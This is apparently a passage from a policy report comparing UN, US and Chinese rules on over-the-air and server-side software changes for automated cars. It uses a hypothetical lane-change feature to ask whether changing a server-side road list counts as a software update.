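Regulation 156 sets out what a manufacturer must achieve, and ISO 24089, a 2023 standard on software update engineering, describes the work in more detail. The standard has requirements for the organisation, the individual project, the car, the update package and the campaign that distributes it. It also covers the infrastructure, meaning the servers and procedures that manage updates and track each car's configuration. The UN's guidance on Regulation 156 refers to ISO 24089, but the regulation makes neither the guidance nor the standard compulsory.

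For the lane-change feature, ISO 24089 covers the server that sends out the update package, but it does not provide a safety process for a server that continually signals to the car where it may change lanes.

UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, does cover that second server. The first threats listed in its annex concern back-end servers, which an attacker may use to attack cars, shut down services that cars rely on, or steal data. An assessor can ask how the manufacturer protects the list of roads, how it controls its cloud provider and how it would recover from an outage. The manufacturer must also watch for attacks after the cars are sold and report to the authority at least once a year.

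But Regulation 155 is about attacks. If a criminal adds a road with traffic lights to the list, the manufacturer has a cybersecurity incident. The regulation gives an assessor little basis for examining the same change when an authorized employee makes it by mistake, even though the cars behave identically.

### The automated-driving rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two regulations on vehicles that drive themselves. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 has similar content but belongs to a separate agreement, which also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

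Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected wait of about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, allows six months for objections. Unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, the regulation will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027.

The draft rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, according to the drafters' explanation in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise contrasts the draft's safety-case approach with a single performance metric. This approach makes sense for software that changes often, since a car can be trained to pass a fixed list of tests, but it also makes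 the assessors' job harder.

A manufacturer has four main duties:

- It needs an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, including the period after sale.
- It has to write a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver.
- It has to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its test tools are credible. A simulator that makes wet roads too grippy, for instance, produces reassuring but worthless results.
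- It has to monitor the cars in service and report specified occurrences to the authorities.

Guidance for assessors was still in preparation in 2026. Under a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors would judge whether the tests cover enough by considering the driving environment, required skills, scenario types and traffic rules together, because none of these is sufficient alone. Assessors may choose their own confirmatory tests, including some outside the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for, which reduces the advantage of training for known tests.

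For monitoring, an October 2026 European Commission paper compares measurements for identifying dangerous driving, using a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 in separating crashes from normal driving, which means it correctly ranks a random crash against a random stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832, and guessing would score 0.5. The drivers were human, though, and automated cars may crash after different warning signs.

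In September 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 still have no instructions for assessing them, and that some assessment instructions don't correspond to any requirement. Two authorities could therefore assess the same safety case differently.

### Remote help and updates in Regulation 185

The regulation refers to remote functions throughout but explains little about them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* counts 19 references in the draft submitted for adoption. The only term defined is "remote termination", which means switching the driving system off from outside until somebody lifts the order. The drafters couldn't agree on definitions for the rest. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the drafters' guidance now gives "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" the same meaning, which is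 that the system needs help with a tactical decision but keeps driving.

European Union law was already clearer on remote driving. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, quoted in DGITM (2024), state that a remote intervention operator "shall not drive the fully automated vehicle". Tesla's practice of letting staff drive a stranded car at up to 10 mph would need a different legal basis in the EU.

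The reporting duties mention cases in which a car needed remote interaction to get through a situation, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts agreed to give no guidance on how to report them. One company could report every remote confirmation at a dark traffic light, while another reported only the cases in which its car was stuck. Authorities would then be unable to compare how much the two fleets depend on remote staff.

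In May 2026 the working group listed remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects that the original rules had not addressed. "System updates and thresholds" is on a separate list for later work, which suggests that the group has not decided how large a change should reopen the assessment. Since then the UK has suggested requirements for what a car does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Both proposals apply to failures like those in San Francisco and Wuhan.

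GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group expects intermediate drafts of the requirements by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. Adoption and the period for objections come after that. Until then, a manufacturer has to deal with these failures under its general duties. An assessor can still reject a safety case that ignores a lost connection, but cannot cite a specific requirement.

### Is a server change a software update?

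Suppose the manufacturer adds 200 roads to the list after the lane-change feature has been approved. This may change the lists in the cars' memory or only the one on the server.

Regulation 156 defines a software update as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version", including a change of configuration parameters. It defines software as the digital data and instructions in an electronic control system, and neither definition mentions servers.

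On a narrow reading of Regulation 156, an update requires a package that the car installs. Approval applies to a vehicle type, and a rented server in a data centre isn't part of the vehicle. If the car queries that server before each lane change and stores nothing, there is no package and no new version, so on this reading the regulation doesn't apply.

The rules can also be read more broadly, in light of their purpose. Regulation 156 requires an assessment of whether a change adds or alters functions and whether the old test results still cover the car. If some of the 200 new roads have sharper bends, the old results may not cover them, wherever the list is stored. The server is also arguably part of the control system, because it supplies data the system needs to make its decision.

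| Change | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cars download and store a longer list of roads | Probably an update, since software includes data | An update |
| The server answers each request from a longer list | Not an update | An update if it alters an approved function |
| The manufacturer retrains a model that runs on the server | Not an update | An update if the car's behaviour depends on the model |
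| Remote staff receive new instructions | Not an update | Not an update, but a change to the safety case |

The narrow reading fits the wording better, because the regulation's rules on installation, battery charge and failed updates make no sense for a server. Under that reading, however, a manufacturer could avoid the update rules by moving a decision from the car to the cloud, which can't have been the intention.

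The manufacturer has other duties even on the narrow reading. If its approval documents state that lane changes work only on certain roads, adding roads to the list makes those documents wrong, and the rules on modifying an approved vehicle may apply even if nobody calls the change an update. For driverless cars, Regulation 185 requires safety management throughout the system's life, which should cover a server that the safety case depends on. These arguments are reasonable, but an authority would have to accept them. A cautious manufacturer can settle the matter in advance by listing the server's program, rules and models in its approval documents and agreeing with the authority on which changes to report.

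There is a similar dispute about learned models. A UN paper on artificial intelligence, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats every retrained model as a new system version that needs new verification and assessment, followed by a controlled update under Regulation 156. In October 2026 the Netherlands presented a different approach, in which the authority would audit the manufacturer's procedures for managing AI instead of approving each new model. This suits weekly releases, but a model that had become worse at detecting children at dusk, for example, could reach the road without the authority seeing it first.

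### The United States

The US manufacturer of the lane-change car needs no approval for its update. It certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, none of which covers automatic lane changes, and can release the feature when it considers the feature ready. If it later determines that the car has a safety defect, it must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days and then offer a free remedy. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall.

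US law therefore does not depend on what counts as an update. If a longer list of roads makes cars change lanes dangerously, the cars' performance is defective, and it hardly matters where the list is stored. The server policy for the Jeep and Waymo's map changes for flooded roads both appear in recall documents. The law's limits are less clear when people are involved. If a remote assistant wrongly tells a car that a school bus's signals are off, the company could argue that the car itself has no defect.

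The drawback of this freedom is that the public may encounter a fault before the regulator does. Under UN rules, an authority would examine the lane-change feature first, but it might still miss the fault, as manufacturers do, and every driver would wait longer for an improvement. Neither arrangement has an obvious advantage for routine bug fixes, which manufacturers under UN rules can often release on their own judgement too.

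The new global rules do not change US law by themselves. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country must start its own process to adopt all or part of the text, or give written reasons for not doing so. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance, and opened a year-long public consultation on 31 July 2026. Possible chapters of the guidance include safety cases, remote assistance and safety monitoring after deployment. NHTSA has also asked to renew compulsory incident reporting for automated cars and driver assistance for three years, with what it says are fewer requirements than before.

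### China

China asks more of manufacturers before they release an update. Since 2021 its industry ministry has prohibited them from adding or updating automated driving functions over the air without approval. A notice that the ministry issued with the market regulator in February 2025 requires manufacturers to file over-the-air updates before sending them. An update that removes a defect counts as a recall and the manufacturer has to file it as one, which stops companies from quietly repairing a dangerous fault under the label of an ordinary improvement.

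The mandatory standard GB 44496-2024 sets technical requirements for software updates, much like those of Regulation 156. It has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. For the lane-change feature, the manufacturer would have to file the update if the driver stays responsible, and obtain approval if the car takes over driving.

China's new standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, appeared on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. Its rules on stopping are particularly relevant after the Wuhan outage. A driverless car that can't continue must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. Under these rules, a manufacturer would find it hard to justify a car stopping in the middle of an elevated road just because its connection failed.

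The UN experts removed from their guidance a passage on choosing where to stop, and postponed the question of what happens when a stopped car contributes to a later collision.

| | UN type approval | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lane-change update | Nine documented points and an extended approval | The manufacturer's own decision | Filing, or approval if the car takes over the driving |
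| If the update proves dangerous | The authority can act on the approval; national recall laws apply | Defect report within five working days, then a recall | Recall, which the manufacturer has to file even if it repairs the fault over the air |
| If only the server changes | Disputed | No permission needed; a recall if the car becomes unsafe | Unclear when the car receives nothing |

### What ISO 26262 requires after sale

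Regulators expect manufacturers to follow recognised engineering standards, so gaps in those standards also matter for approvals. The clauses of ISO 26262 include a process for safety claims once a car is on the road, although engineers sometimes conclude otherwise because the standard defines a safety case by evidence from development.

The change management clause in part 8 applies throughout a product's life. Each change request needs an analysis of its effect on safety and on existing documents, a decision by responsible people, and a record of what they did. Other parts require the company to make someone responsible for functional safety after production starts and to monitor cars in the field for safety-related incidents. A manufacturer that sent out the lane-change update without checking its safety case would violate the standard.

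The criticism is right in a narrower sense. ISO 26262 requires a company to respond to changes and incidents, but sets no rate of events at which a claim in the safety case stops being valid. Its monitoring covers only malfunctions, so a car that misjudges the depth of flood water falls under ISO 21448, which has its own clause on monitoring cars in use. And if a cloud operator changes a server, the change process in ISO 26262 might not start because nobody submits a change request.

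The third edition, still a draft in late 2026, might narrow this last gap. Its process for interfacing with outside applications could require the car maker and the operator to agree on who reports which changes. Until ISO publishes the new edition, the 2018 edition applies, and car makers have to get such an agreement into their contracts with the operator.
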